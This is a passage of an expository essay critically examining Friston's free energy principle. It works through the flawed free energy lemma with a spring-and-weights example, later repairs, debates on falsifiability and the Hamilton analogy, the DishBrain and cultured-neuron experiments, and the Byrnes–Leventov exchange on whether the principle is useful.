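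The fuse example answers the objection that a blanket must stay in one place or keep the same matter. It does not establish that a flame has a Markov blanket, because every account the algorithm considers has the separation between object and environment built in. Testing that would require measuring how much the flame and its surroundings still depend on each other once the boundary is known, as Aguilera and colleagues did for the six spins. Beck and Ramstead do not claim to have found the boundaries that exist in nature. They consider a label good if it helps to predict and compress observations, without any "metaphysical significance", and on that point they are close to Bruineberg and colleagues.

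## From persisting to inferring: the free energy lemma

In 2007, Friston and Stephan argued that a system has to keep its free energy low to last. Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, found this kind of argument "somewhat tautological" and reversed it, claiming that any system that lasts and has a Markov blanket will appear to minimise free energy, and therefore to infer what lies outside it. If this were right, inference would follow from physics, and we would not need to assume that the system has a brain or a purpose.

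The argument depends on a result that Friston called the free energy lemma. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, divided the argument into six steps and found an error or an unstated assumption in nearly all of them.

### Four weights between two walls

One of their examples is simple enough to show what each step claims. It has a mechanical equivalent, four weights in a row in a thick liquid. Five identical springs connect the weights to each other and to a wall at each end, and molecules of the liquid knock the weights about at random. From left to right, the weights stand for the external state x, the sensory state o, the active state a and the internal state μ. Each letter gives a weight's distance from its resting position. In suitable units, the average rates of change are

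x: −x + o/2

o: −o + x/2 + a/2

a: −a + o/2 + μ/2

μ: −μ + a/2.

After a while, the weights settle into a Gaussian steady-state density p(x, o, a, μ). Arrangements that stretch the springs more are less probable.

Friston begins by writing the average motion of the whole system as a climb towards more probable states:

f = (Γ + R) ∇ ln p.

Here f is the average rate of change of all the states, and the gradient ∇ ln p points in the direction in which ln p rises fastest. Γ is the strength of the random disturbances. R is the solenoidal part of the motion, which circulates without changing the density. For the springs, Γ is 1 and R is zero, so μ changes at a rate equal to the slope of ln p along μ.

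Friston finds it remarkable that internal states climb a density that includes external states, with which they have no direct contact. He writes that internal and active states "behave as if they know where they are". In the springs example, the slope of ln p along μ is −μ + a/2, which does not contain the external state x, so μ can climb the density without direct contact with x.

The next step keeps only the internal and active states and averages over the external ones. The internal part is

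f_μ = (Γ_μμ + R_μμ) ∇_μ ln p(o, a, μ),

where the subscripts pick out the parts of f, Γ, R and the gradient that concern μ. The active part has the same form.

Then comes the lemma. It asserts that there is a belief q(x | μ) about the external state, which depends only on the internal state, and a free energy

F(o, a, μ) = −ln p(o, a, μ) + D[ q(x | μ) || p(x | o, a, μ) ],

such that the internal and active states move downhill on F exactly as they move uphill on ln p(o, a, μ). The first term is the surprise of the system's own states. The second is the divergence of the belief from the posterior. In this argument, the steady-state density serves as the generative model.

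The fourth step is that if the same motion follows the slopes of both F and ln p(o, a, μ), the divergence must have zero slope along a and μ. Friston takes this to mean that the divergence is at its minimum, and concludes in the fifth step that the belief equals the posterior. For the springs, the posterior for x is a Gaussian with mean o/2 and variance 1. In the final step, he interprets the equality to mean that the internal states "appear to have solved the problem of Bayesian inference", because they encode the right belief about the outside.

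### A belief that never changes

Biehl and colleagues chose this system because it satisfies every step up to the fourth but not the fifth. Suppose the belief is that x is around 10, with a variance of 1, whatever the internal weight does. Its divergence from the posterior is (10 − o/2)² / 2, which is 50 nats when the sensory weight is at rest. The formula contains neither a nor μ, so its slopes along both are zero and the lemma holds. The same is true if 10 is replaced by any other number, so there is no limit to how wrong the belief can be.

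Friston's inference fails for two reasons. First, a quantity that does not vary with a or μ has no minimum along them. Second, even a true minimum need not be zero, because the internal state may be unable to encode the posterior.

For the springs, if the mean of the belief changed with μ, the slope of the divergence along μ would depend on o, so it could not be zero for every position of the sensory weight. The lemma therefore holds only for beliefs whose mean does not depend on the internal weight, which is the opposite of what Friston wanted to show.

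In other systems, the lemma itself is false. Biehl and colleagues give an example in which the only influence between the states is that the active state pushes the external one:

x: −x + a/2.

The other three states return to rest. The expected value of x is then a/4, so the posterior changes whenever the active state a does. The belief doesn't change with a, because it depends only on μ, which a doesn't affect. The divergence therefore changes with a, and a descent on F gives the wrong motion. For instance, if the belief stays centred on zero with a fixed variance, a descent on F would return the active state to rest about 6% faster than it actually returns.

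Friston missed such cases because he assumed in his proof that a suitable belief exists and worked out the consequences. One could let the belief depend on o and a as well, and set it equal to the posterior. The lemma would then hold for every system with a steady state, but the internal states would no longer encode the belief.

### Terms that went missing

The second step is also incomplete when R is not zero. The internal state's rate of change then generally depends on the slopes of ln p along o and a as well as along μ, but Friston's equation omits the o and a terms. In a four-variable example from Biehl and colleagues, this omission removes about half of the sensory state's influence on the internal state. A later version of the theory restored some of the terms, but Biehl and colleagues show that this version is still not general enough, and that the lemma can fail even when all the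 terms are included.

Another problem is what counts as a Markov blanket. As with the leaky buckets, the right pattern of direct influences doesn't guarantee independence in the steady state. Biehl and colleagues show that independence in the steady state doesn't guarantee that a boundary blocks direct influence either. In one of their examples, the inside and outside affect each other directly, with a strength of about 0.08, but this effect exactly cancels the indirect ones, so the inside and outside are independent given the blanket.

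The first step is safer, but it assumes that disturbances are Gaussian and have no memory, and that Γ and R are the same in every state. In nonlinear systems, both can vary. Biehl and colleagues show that their counterexamples also apply to another version of Friston's argument, which treats velocity, acceleration and so on as separate states.

The objections from Biehl and colleagues do not affect models that assume a free-energy-minimising agent from the start, such as the simulated arm that reached for a target. In such a model, a researcher writes down the agent's generative model and makes the agent descend its free energy. The lemma was supposed to show that agents of this kind arise wherever something with a boundary persists. Without it, researchers have to justify the assumption separately for each system. Biehl and colleagues leave open whether someone could repair the argument.

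### Letting averages carry the belief

Friston's collaborators did much of the repair work. In his doctoral thesis, *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), Lancelot Da Costa recalls that the principle was "a physicist's intuition" without rigorous foundations when he began studying it. In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, he, Friston and Thomas Parr write of the objections that "some are correct and none confound the FEP".

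They answer partly by narrowing the claim. They require both blanket conditions and also exclude solenoidal coupling between the internal and active states on one side and the external and sensory states on the other. This deals with the missing terms and rules out the example in which the active state pushes the external one.

The restriction is milder than an earlier one, under which, as Biehl and colleagues pointed out, an agent's active states could not directly influence external states at all. Now they can, provided that external and sensory states circulate together. But once the other states are known, the present active state must give no further information about the external states. A driver with an unreliable speedometer would not meet this condition, because the position of the pedal helps the driver judge the car's speed.

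The more important change is that, in the new version, the belief is carried by the expected internal state given the blanket, instead of the internal state at a given moment. *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025), a physics review, presents the principle similarly. Each blanket state has a most likely internal state and a most likely external state, and a *synchronisation map* leads from one to the other.

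Biehl and colleagues accept that their counterexamples do not apply to this version, but they regard it as a different theory. The expected internal state is a function of the blanket, so it is unclear why the belief should belong to the inside of the system and not to the blanket.

The map may also not exist. For the springs, the expected internal displacement is a/2 and the expected external one is o/2. When a is 0, the expected internal displacement is 0 whether o is 2 or −2, but the expected external displacement is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second. The expected internal state therefore can't encode a belief about the outside that is right in both cases. The springs satisfy all the conditions set by Friston, Da Costa and Parr, so they are a counterexample to the claim that the blanket alone guarantees that each expected internal state corresponds to one posterior. Friston, Da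 Costa and Parr even suggest that chains like this one may be ubiquitous where forces act over short distances.

Their own example is a mercury thermometer. The external state is the temperature of the room, the sensory state is the temperature of the bulb, the active state is the volume of the mercury, and the internal state is the height of the column. They don't discuss why the example works. The volume follows the bulb's temperature almost exactly, so the two can't vary independently as the middle weights can.

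For the springs, conditioning on the sensory weight alone restores the map. The expected internal displacement is then o/3, and the expected external displacement is 1.5 times as large. This gives exactly the right belief, but only on average. The table compares this belief with those based on the internal weight's actual position. All the beliefs have a variance of 1.

| Centre of the belief about x | Average divergence from the posterior, in nats |
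|---|---|
| 1.5 times the expected μ, given o | 0 |
| 1.5 times the actual μ | 1.50 |
| A quarter of the actual μ | 0.25 |
| Always zero | 0.30 |

Applying the map to the actual internal weight is five times worse than holding a fixed belief. The best rule that uses only the weight's current position, which is to take a quarter of μ, is barely better than a fixed belief.

Friston, Da Costa and Parr accept that inference appears only on average. They compare this with how neuroscientists average a brain's responses to many presentations of a stimulus. But averaging helps a researcher see a signal through noise, whereas an animal has to act on a single presentation. The comparison is more convincing for brains in which many neurons carry the same signal, since their noise can cancel within one response.

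### Does it matter how wrong the belief is?

Biehl and colleagues objected that the divergence could be arbitrarily large. Friston, Da Costa and Parr answer that its size does not matter as long as it is constant, because adding a constant to F leaves its slopes unchanged. They also admit that nothing guarantees it is constant.

This answer allows, for example, a belief that always places the outside weight 10 units to the right of where the posterior does. The divergence is 50 nats for every position of the blanket, so the system moves exactly as it would with the correct belief. Yet anyone who relied on this belief to find the outside weight would miss it every time. The answer preserves free energy as a way to describe the motion, but the motion no longer shows whether the belief is accurate.

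Another option is to set the belief equal to the posterior by definition. The inference is then exact, but Friston, Da Costa and Parr acknowledge that one can't specify how the internal states encode the belief. If one does specify a form for the belief, such as a Gaussian, it may not equal the posterior. They conclude that the principle claims that one can always read self-organisation as "approximating approximate Bayesian inference", not that self-organisation minimises variational free energy. This claim is much weaker than the 2013 lemma.

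### Histories instead of states

*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) rebuilds the argument without assuming a steady state. It defines blankets over whole histories, or paths. Such a blanket exists if the groups of states influence each other in the right pattern and the disturbances to the different groups are independent. This answers the objection about the two blanket conditions. The terms missing from the old second step don't arise either, because the argument no longer starts from a steady-state density.

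Each blanket path has a most likely internal path, the one that the inside would follow if nothing disturbed it, and a conditional density over external paths. If different blanket paths always lead to different most likely internal paths, the most likely internal path identifies the blanket path and therefore the density over external paths. Friston and colleagues define q as that density, so the divergence is zero by definition, free energy equals surprise, and the most likely internal path minimises both. They describe the proof as "straightforward by construction", and it is valid.

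The argument depends almost entirely on the assumption that different blanket paths lead to different internal paths. Friston and colleagues build this assumption into their definition of a "particle", the kind of thing to which the principle applies. They argue that, for nonlinear systems, many maps between spaces of paths have this property. This makes it plausible that some systems qualify but doesn't show that any particular organism does.

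The springs do not meet this condition. The internal weight responds only to the active one, so its most likely path depends only on where the active weight has been. Two histories with the same active path but different sensory paths therefore lead to the same most likely internal path, even though they are evidence of different events outside. If nothing disturbed the active weight, its motion would also reveal the sensory path, and the condition would hold. Friston and colleagues consider particles large enough for random disturbances to average out in this way. But if the springs' sensory weight were also undisturbed, the internal path would reveal the external path exactly, leaving no uncertainty to reason about. Organisms could still face uncertainty because their senses respond to only some features of the world.

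A brain has far more neurons than sense receptors, so it might meet the condition more easily than a single weight. Taken literally, though, the condition requires the brain to keep every detail of its sensory history. It would be enough for the brain to keep the details that are relevant to the outside world. Whether it does is an empirical question, which can't be settled by showing that the brain has a boundary.

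*On Bayesian Mechanics* distinguishes three ways of applying these ideas, called path-tracking, mode-tracking and mode-matching. It describes systems that "look as if" they estimate the causes of their sensations. Friston and colleagues are similarly cautious, arguing that the blanket hides a system's internal dynamics, so an observer can say only that the inside looks as if it is inferring the outside.

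### From correlation to belief

Two papers from 2026 differ over how general the repaired result is. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* reports that, given a Markov blanket, inference follows under "fairly general" physical assumptions. For the version based on states, *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* requires not only a blanket but also a steady-state density and a smooth map between expected internal and external states. Its test system is a simulation of two reacting chemicals that form spots which grow and divide. The steady-state density of that system would be a function of about 2.1 million variables, so the conditions are demanding even in a computer model. The springs support the stricter account because they have an exact blanket but no such map.

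A system that met the conditions could still be wrong about the world. In *Information mechanics*, Isomura (2026) argues that Bayesian updating guarantees only that beliefs are coherent under an assumed model, because the same observations can fit many models. Internal states also can't contain more information about hidden causes than the observations do. For the springs, the sensory weight carries 0.235 nats of information about the outside weight, and the internal weight carries 0.032. The loss is sure to be small if the internal state preserves nearly everything needed to reconstruct the observations, but a state that dropped only irrelevant details would also lose no information about the hidden causes.

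Because the partition is symmetric, the environment also infers the system in this sense, as Millidge and colleagues note. Another line of research uses stricter conditions for attributing beliefs to a system. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025), a physical system can be said to have a Bayesian prior only if there is an *interpretation map* that assigns a belief to each internal state, and those beliefs change as Bayes' rule requires when an input arrives.

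Suppose the animal that sniffs for food contains a counter that goes up by one when it smells food and down by one when it doesn't. Since a smell is four times as likely when food is near as when it is far, we can read a count of n as odds of 9 × 4ⁿ that food is near. The counter starts at zero, meaning odds of 9 to 1, or a probability of 0.9. After one sniff with no smell, the count is −1, meaning odds of 2.25 to 1, or a probability of 0.692. Bayes' rule gives the same result, and the two agree for any count and any further sniff. A counter that stuck at 10 would no longer match Bayes' rule after the next smell of food, although its count would still be closely correlated with the presence of food.

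This test is much harder to pass than correlation, but more than one interpretation can pass it. The counter is just as consistent if a count of zero stands for even odds, or if the belief is about something else that would make the smell four times as likely, such as a rival animal carrying food. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) accepts that the choice of map "belongs to the observer and not to the system itself". To tell whether the count was about food or rivals, an observer would have to look at how the counter came to be there and what the animal does when the count is high.

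## Principle or hypothesis: can it be tested, and is it useful?

No observation could refute the free energy principle, and Friston does not see this as a weakness. He compares the principle to Hamilton's principle of stationary action, from which physicists derive laws of motion, and thinks experiments can refute only process theories such as predictive coding. But in a comment on *AI and Agency*, an interview with Friston on The Brains Blog, Wolfgang Stegemann lists unfalsifiability first among the flaws that he says make the principle "scientifically inadequate" as a theory of mind.

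### What Hamilton's principle leaves open

Hamilton's principle concerns a quantity called *action*. For a thrown ball, this is its kinetic energy minus its potential energy, added up over the whole flight. Suppose someone throws a one-kilogram ball straight up and catches it two seconds later. It rises 4.9 metres, and its action is −32 joule-seconds. If it had risen half as high in the same time, its action would have been −24, and if it had risen twice as high, its action would have been zero. The path the ball actually takes has the lowest action. In some other systems the action is only stationary, meaning that small changes to the path barely affect it.

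The ball's *Lagrangian* is its kinetic energy minus its potential energy. Other systems have other Lagrangians, and Hamilton's principle does not specify them. If the ball rose six metres, physicists would keep the principle and look for a force missing from the Lagrangian. In *Thoughts on the Falsifiability of the Free Energy Principle* (2020), Beren Millidge points out that one can also work backwards from an observed motion to a Lagrangian, and that every law of motion presumably has a Lagrangian that fits it. Falsifiability may therefore be the wrong way to judge a principle's scientific value. In *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (2022), Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston compare trying to falsify the free energy principle to trying to falsify calculus.

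No experiment can refute a theorem, but its proof may contain a mistake, as the proof of the free energy lemma did, or the theorem may not apply to the object in question. A surveyor who measured a large enough triangle on the Earth's surface would find that Pythagoras's theorem does not hold there, because the surface is curved. Whether a cat has a Markov blanket is likewise an empirical question, of the kind that Aguilera and colleagues answered for six magnets.

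### An analogy and its limits

In *Forced Friends*, Radomski and Dołęga (2024) counted at least ten publications that compare the free energy principle with Hamilton's principle. These range from claiming a loose similarity to calling the free energy principle "just an example" of Hamilton's. If the two were equivalent, they would apply to the same systems. But Hamilton's principle in its standard form applies to systems that conserve energy and whose motion could equally well run backwards. Organisms don't meet these conditions, because they take in food, give off heat and grow old. So if the free energy principle applies to organisms, it is not equivalent to Hamilton's.

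The argument works against equivalence, but the two kinds of system are less sharply divided than it implies. A ball slowed by drag proportional to its speed loses energy, yet one can derive its motion from Hamilton's principle by multiplying the usual Lagrangian by a factor that grows exponentially with time. Radomski and Dołęga acknowledge that such special cases exist, but point out that nobody has a general method for finding them.

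They also examine an attempt to bridge the gap for morphogenesis, the process by which tissues and organs take shape. Kuchling and colleagues added a friction term to Hamilton's principle, assumed that groups of cells follow the path of least action on average, and then replaced the action with free energy. The friction term covers only drag proportional to speed. If a group of cells loses energy in some other way, a modeller can enlarge the group until the loss stays inside it, and the theory does not determine which groups are legitimate. The simulation reproduced two effects that biologists had produced in living tissue, but this does not show that the cells obey either principle.

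Radomski and Dołęga conclude that the free energy principle is only formally analogous to Hamilton's principle, roughly as Ohm's law for electric current is to Poiseuille's law for fluid in a pipe. Such an analogy can help theorists develop their equations, but it can't show that the free energy principle will do for biology what Hamilton's principle did for physics.

Friston's point about falsifiability requires only an analogy with Hamilton's principle, since a principle can be irrefutable without covering the same systems. But physicists value Hamilton's principle partly because one recipe, kinetic minus potential energy, works for balls, pendulums and planets and predicts motions that nobody has yet observed, not because the principle is irrefutable. The free energy principle has no comparable recipe for generative models. Ramstead and colleagues themselves write that the generative model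 does "most of the heavy lifting" in any application, and that specifying it is often far from trivial.

### Maps of things that behave like maps

Bruineberg and colleagues complain that Friston and others mistake Markov blankets, which are features of a scientist's model, for features of the system being modelled. The same complaint applies to inference, since a scientist can usefully describe a cell as making inferences even if the cell does not really make any.

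Ramstead and colleagues reply that their map is a probability distribution over all the states of a thing and its surroundings. In that distribution, the thing's internal states vary with the external ones, so a scientist can read the internal states as estimates of the external ones. The scientist then has a map of something that behaves as if it were a map, and need not claim that the thing calculates anything, just as a planet can follow its orbit without solving equations. Friston similarly writes in *The Physics of ‘As If’* that creatures like us may look as if we are making simplifying approximations.

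This answers the charge of confusion, but it leaves the word "inference" with very little meaning. Ramstead and colleagues say that anything coupled to something else estimates it "in a very trivial sense", and they count estimation as inference by definition. Saying that a bacterium infers the sugar level around it then means only that its chemistry varies with that level. They also assume that anything with a Markov blanket has a function linking its average internal states to external ones, but the row of four weights joined by springs has a blanket and no such function.

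They also argue that the free energy principle gives the best possible model of a system, given what the modeller knows, because minimising free energy is equivalent to maximising entropy under a constraint, as in the dice puzzle. The equivalence is correct, but the generative model supplies the constraint. If a modeller swapped the joint probabilities for "near" and "far" for the animal that smelled nothing, the same optimal method would give a belief of 0.308 that food is near, instead of 0.692. Similarly, if half the dice had shown a one and half a three, they would still have averaged 2, and the method would still have put the share of twos at about 25%. Ramstead and colleagues accept that someone can hold an optimal map of the wrong territory, so experiments are still needed to find out which territory one is in.

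### Neurons that play Pong

Supporters of the principle often cite an experiment in which neurons in a dish learned to play a version of Pong, a computer game in which a paddle has to hit a moving ball. For *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (2022), Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues grew brain cells from mouse embryos or human stem cells on a chip covered with electrodes. They connected the chip to the game and called the system DishBrain. Eight electrodes stimulated the cells in a pattern that depended on the ball's position. Activity in some regions of the culture moved the paddle up, and activity in others moved it down. After a hit, every electrode gave the same burst, at 100 pulses a second for a tenth of a second. After a miss, the cells received unpredictable stimulation for four seconds, and the ball restarted in a random direction.

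The researchers hypothesized that neurons change their activity to avoid unpredictable input. If so, the cultures should get better at the game without any reward, because hitting the ball keeps their input predictable. Each session lasted 20 minutes, and the researchers compared the average number of consecutive hits in the first five minutes with the average in the remaining 15.

| What controlled the paddle | Sessions | Did rallies get longer? |
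|---|---|---|
| Mouse neurons | 101, from 9 cultures | Yes |
| Human neurons | 138, from 11 cultures | Yes |
| Neurons with no information about the ball | 42, from 20 cultures | No |
| Chips with fluid but no cells | 80, from 6 chips | No |
| Random noise in a computer | 38, from 3 random seeds | No |

After the first five minutes, both kinds of neurons also had longer rallies than every control group. The human neurons started out worse than the chips without cells, so part of their improvement was recovery from a poor start. Random noise moved the paddle more than the neurons did, so the neurons probably didn't improve just by moving it more.

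The statistics probably overstate the evidence. The p-value for the human neurons is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, which is what one gets by treating all 138 sessions as independent. But they came from only 11 cultures, and sessions with the same culture probably resemble each other. The learning was also short-lived, since the cultures seemed to relearn the game in each session.

A further experiment, with 486 sessions, varied the feedback. After a miss, some cultures received the usual stimulation and some received silence for the same length of time. The rest received no feedback, and the ball simply bounced back. Only the cultures with the usual stimulation improved significantly over time. Those that received silence still did better in the later part of the session than those without feedback.

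That last result is awkward for a theory about avoiding surprise, because four seconds of silence is predictable, like a dark room. If the cultures sought predictable input from one moment to the next, they should have learned to miss the ball. Kagan and colleagues suggest that hitting the ball still makes input more predictable overall, because a miss restarts the ball in a random direction. This may be right, but then the theory's prediction depends on the period over which one measures predictability.

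They also measured the entropy of the neurons' own activity as a proxy for average surprise. It rose after unpredictable stimulation, as they had predicted. But once they adjusted for the amount of firing, entropy was even higher after silence, from which the cultures had learned less. They describe the results as supportive but not conclusive.

The cultures' improvement can also be explained without reference to surprise. Rapid stimulation can strengthen connections between neurons, so the burst after a hit might reinforce the activity that led to the hit, while the irregular stimulation after a miss might disrupt the activity that led to the miss. Kagan and colleagues raise this possibility as a mechanism by which free energy might fall. A reinforcement learning theorist could call the burst a reward and the noise a punishment. All these accounts predict that the cultures will improve,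 because the feedback for hits and misses differed in rate and duration as well as predictability.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving a culture exactly the same four-second sequence after every miss. If the culture avoids surprise, it should learn less as the sequence becomes predictable. If the stimulation works by disrupting connections, the culture should learn about as much as before.

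If the neuron cultures had failed to learn, that would not have counted against the free energy principle. Friston, who took part in the study, could have said that the cultures had a different generative model from the one he had assumed. An observation supports a claim only if it is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false, and the principle allows a culture either to learn or not to learn. At most, the experiment supports the narrower hypothesis that neurons act to avoid unpredictable input.

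### Neurons that separate two sources

Partygoers can follow one voice in a noisy room, an ability engineers call *blind source separation*. In *Cultured Cortical Neurons Can Perform Blind Source Separation*, Isomura, Kotani and Jimbo (2015) found that rat neurons in a dish can learn a simple version of this task. *In vitro neural networks minimise variational free energy* (Isomura and Friston, 2018) then compared such neurons with an ideal Bayesian observer. In *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023) ran the most demanding test by trying to predict how cultures would change as they learned.

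In this experiment, each of two hidden sources was on or off at random, and the pattern changed every second. Sixteen electrodes copied source 1 with probability 0.75 and source 2 with probability 0.25, and another sixteen did the reverse. So when only source 1 was on, about twelve electrodes in the first group and four in the second stimulated the cells. The researchers repeated the same sequence of 256 patterns in 100 sessions.

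Some neurons came to respond mainly to source 1 and others mainly to source 2. This effect was weaker under a drug that blocks a receptor involved in learning, and also under drugs that made the neurons more or less excitable. Isomura and colleagues explain the effects of changing excitability by treating it as a prior for how often the sources are on. Each source was on about half the time, and a simulated network also learned poorly when they set its prior to 0.8 or 0.2 instead of 0.5. A simpler explanation would also fit these results, since neurons that fire at nearly everything or hardly at all provide little information for any learning rule to use.

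For the main test, the researchers fitted a model to the first ten sessions in each of 30 experiments and used it to predict the other ninety. The error in the predicted connection strengths stayed below 4%, and the model predicted more than 80% of the responses in the last session. The low error is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers didn't measure the connections directly but estimated them by fitting the same type of model to the later responses. The 80% accuracy would be more informative if compared with the accuracy of a forecast that assumes nothing changes after session ten.

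The model is a standard neural network, and a single unit is enough to show why it is also a Bayesian one. Suppose the unit receives an input of 1 when the animal in the earlier example smells food and 0 when it doesn't, and fires at a rate of

1 / (1 + exp(−(h + w × input)))

as a fraction of its maximum. Here h is the unit's excitability and w is the strength of its connection. If h is 0.811 and w is 2.773, the unit fires at 0.692 without a smell and 0.973 with one, which are exactly the posterior probabilities that food is near. A Bayesian can say that h and w encode a prior and a likelihood. A physiologist can call them excitability and connection strength and will predict the same firing.

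Isomura and colleagues show that the correspondence also covers learning. They integrate the equation for the network's activity to find a cost function that the activity lowers, and show that this function equals variational free energy, apart from small terms, under a suitable generative model. The learning rule that lowers the same function is a form of Hebb's rule combined with a process that keeps activity stable. Assuming this rule from the start, without considering free energy, would lead to the same predictions.

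The experiment therefore cannot show that the neurons have beliefs as well as connections. It does test the falsifiable claim that fast changes in firing and slow changes in connections lower the same quantity. Many other learning rules are compatible with the same pattern of firing, and most would predict different changes. Isomura and colleagues grant that finding a Bayesian description of the data would not be enough, because one arguably always exists. The review *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems* could therefore have been more cautious in calling such studies strong evidence for predictive processing.

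### A truism must earn its place

In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, Byrnes asks whether the principle is a useful tautology. He does not object to tautologies as such, since every theorem is one in the sense that it follows from its premises. He contrasts the principle with Noether's theorem, which links each symmetry in the laws of physics to a quantity that stays constant. For instance, because the laws are the same in every direction, a molecule floating undisturbed in space keeps its angular momentum. A physicist could prove this without the theorem, but the proof would look much like a proof of the theorem. People who try to avoid Noether's theorem keep running into it, whereas mathematical trivia comes up only when someone mentions it.

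Byrnes considers the free energy principle trivial because he has yet to see a concrete claim about the brain's algorithms that is easier to discuss with it than without it. He accepts that the cortex has a generative model that predicts sensory input and learns from its errors, but that idea is older than the principle. Jakob Hohwy argues in *A preposterous principle* that nobody can accept the principle for part of the mind and reject it for the rest. Byrnes can limit his claim to the cortex without contradiction, because it is an ordinary hypothesis that does not depend on the principle.

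Byrnes also doubts that a principle that covers bacteria as well as people is a good starting point for explaining human curiosity. A commenter replied that Hamiltonian mechanics, a close relative of Hamilton's principle, covers both atoms and stars. Byrnes answered that nobody would say stars burn hydrogen "as a consequence of Hamiltonian mechanics", but people do write that agents learn a model of their environment in order to minimise free energy. An organism in a perfectly uniform environment could stay alive without learning anything, and the principle would still apply to it. One can check any claim about what the principle implies by trying to imagine an organism that survives without doing the thing in question. If one can imagine such an organism, the principle does not imply it.

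### Thermostats and lizards

Byrnes argues that active inference can make simple systems harder to understand, and illustrates this with a quiz about a thermostat that turns on a heater when a room gets cold. He asks what happens if the mechanism is slightly sticky, or if the heater can turn on only once an hour. He also asks what happens if there are two thermostats, and the heater comes on only when both call for heat, or when either one does.

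Treating a thermostat as a feedback system makes it easy to work out how it will behave. For example, a sticky mechanism will make the temperature swing more widely. If two thermostats set to 20 °C and 22 °C control the same heater, the room will stay near 20 °C when both have to call for heat and near 22 °C when either is enough. In the terms of the free energy principle, one can also say that each thermostat predicts a constant temperature and the heater makes the prediction come true. But combining the two predictions by Bayes' rule, with equal precision, gives 21 °C, which is wrong in both cases. A better model would give the right temperature, but only after the modeller had built in the wiring, which is already enough to work out the answer.

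Roman Leventov, in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, objects that control theory suits engineered machines but is much less complete for brains and trained neural networks. This is reasonable, since nobody has a wiring diagram of a brain that they could use in this way. *An approach to non-equilibrium statistical physics using variational Bayesian inference* (2024) also claims that the principle is more tractable than working directly with equations for random systems. To establish this, people who use the principle would have to answer questions about a complicated system better than people who don't.

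In another of Byrnes's examples, a lizard's brain runs a reinforcement learning algorithm that rewards warmth when the lizard is cold and coolness when it is hot, so the lizard moves to warm or cool places accordingly. One can also describe the lizard as fulfilling a prediction that its temperature will stay constant, but Byrnes thinks this only adds confusion. Leventov replies that assuming reinforcement learning is no more justified than assuming active inference, and that scientists should find out which better predicts the lizard's behavior. Leventov is right about real lizards, but Byrnes stipulated the algorithm in his example.

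Leventov prefers active inference because it is more general and includes reinforcement learning as a special case. However, a more general theory rules out less, so the same successful prediction supports it less than it would support a narrower theory.

### Explicit predictions and separate algorithms

A weather-forecasting computer and a thermostat both "predict" in the language of active inference. Byrnes thinks that using one word for both obscures what is special about the cortex, which can build detailed models of the world and use them to plan. He defines explicit prediction as producing a signal now that is optimised to match a different signal that will arrive later, which the computer does but the thermostat does not. Despite this definition, Leventov complains that Byrnes never defines the difference between explicit and implicit prediction.

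In answering this point, Leventov concedes that the free energy principle, in its recent version based on histories, concerns beliefs about the present, whereas an agent also needs preferences about the future. He finds the usual step from beliefs to preferences unconvincing, and treats active inference as a theory of agency that the principle inspired but does not imply. He calls active inference "doomed" as a general theory because it assumes that an agent can combine all its beliefs into one coherent whole. He still expects it to remain useful, as Newton's mechanics has.

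Byrnes also argues that revising beliefs and choosing actions need different algorithms. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.3 soon learns from the weather what the forecast should have been. But when a shopkeeper sells twelve loaves at £5 each, the sales don't show how many would have sold at £4. The shopkeeper has to try other prices to find out, and reinforcement learning is designed for this kind of trial and error.

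This is convincing when an agent does not know what its actions will do. If it has a good model of their effects, it can use the error to calculate a better action, as the simulated arm did when it reached for a target. A single procedure can then serve for both. Learning that model is a prediction problem, but gathering the data still takes experiments like the shopkeeper's.

Leventov responds that perception and action depend on each other too closely to be studied separately. He compares them to the two halves of a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces fake data and the other tries to detect it. The comparison supports studying the halves together, but not treating them as one algorithm, because the two networks are trained on opposing objectives. Gottwald and Braun found that most active inference models adjust beliefs and plans by separate minimisations,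 which fits Byrnes's claim.

### A definition instead of an algorithm

One commenter on Byrnes's post defends the principle by arguing that its supporters welcome the word "tautology" because they are trying to define an agent, and definitions are tautologies. Mathematicians once assumed that any property defines a set, and discovered the contradiction in this only when they tried to state it precisely. A precise account of how matter can have beliefs might reveal similar problems in our ordinary idea of belief.

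The commenter thinks reinforcement learning defines agents badly. Someone who carries an umbrella on a dry day might wrongly expect rain or just like umbrellas, and behaviour alone doesn't show which. The free energy principle would instead define a type of agent by how often each combination of observation and action occurs at its boundary.

This avoids the ambiguity but leaves out how agents would behave if their circumstances changed. The commuter who takes the train only because her car keeps breaking down would count as the same type of agent as one who likes trains, if both travelled equally often and saw the same things on the way. Yet they would behave differently once a mechanic repaired the car.

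The commenter also suggests a use in AI safety. One could record how often people take each action and get each outcome, train an AI system to match those frequencies, and then make good outcomes slightly more frequent while keeping the actions typical of people. Byrnes doubts this would work for difficult tasks, because many human actions, such as deciding what to think about, are invisible, and an inventor's results are by definition missing from the records.

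He also replies that definitions and algorithms serve different purposes. If he fully understood a robot's algorithm, he could predict everything it did without knowing whether it had beliefs. He would be interested in a definition that counted him as an agent but excluded rocks and flames, though he would then try to restate it without free energy. The commenter's aim is legitimate, and failing to help engineers does not count against it. But a definition has to separate agents from non-agents, and requiring a Markov blanket does not exclude rocks.

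When asked for a concrete claim about the brain, Leventov cited DishBrain, an experiment that trained neurons with unpredictable input. He thought it would be hard to make sense of without active inference. It is a weak example, because strengthened and disrupted connections can also explain it. But the idea for the training came from the free energy principle, which shows that the principle can lead to new experiments. Byrnes asks only whether the principle makes things easier to explain, so his test doesn't count this kind of usefulness, although a false theory can also lead to good experiments.

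Five months after Leventov's reply, Isomura and colleagues published predictions that come closer to what Byrnes asked for. They start from how neurons respond and derive how the connections between them will change, which a physiologist would otherwise have to measure or guess. So far they have done this for a model with one layer of units and two hidden sources.

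## What agency requires, and whether minimising free energy supplies it

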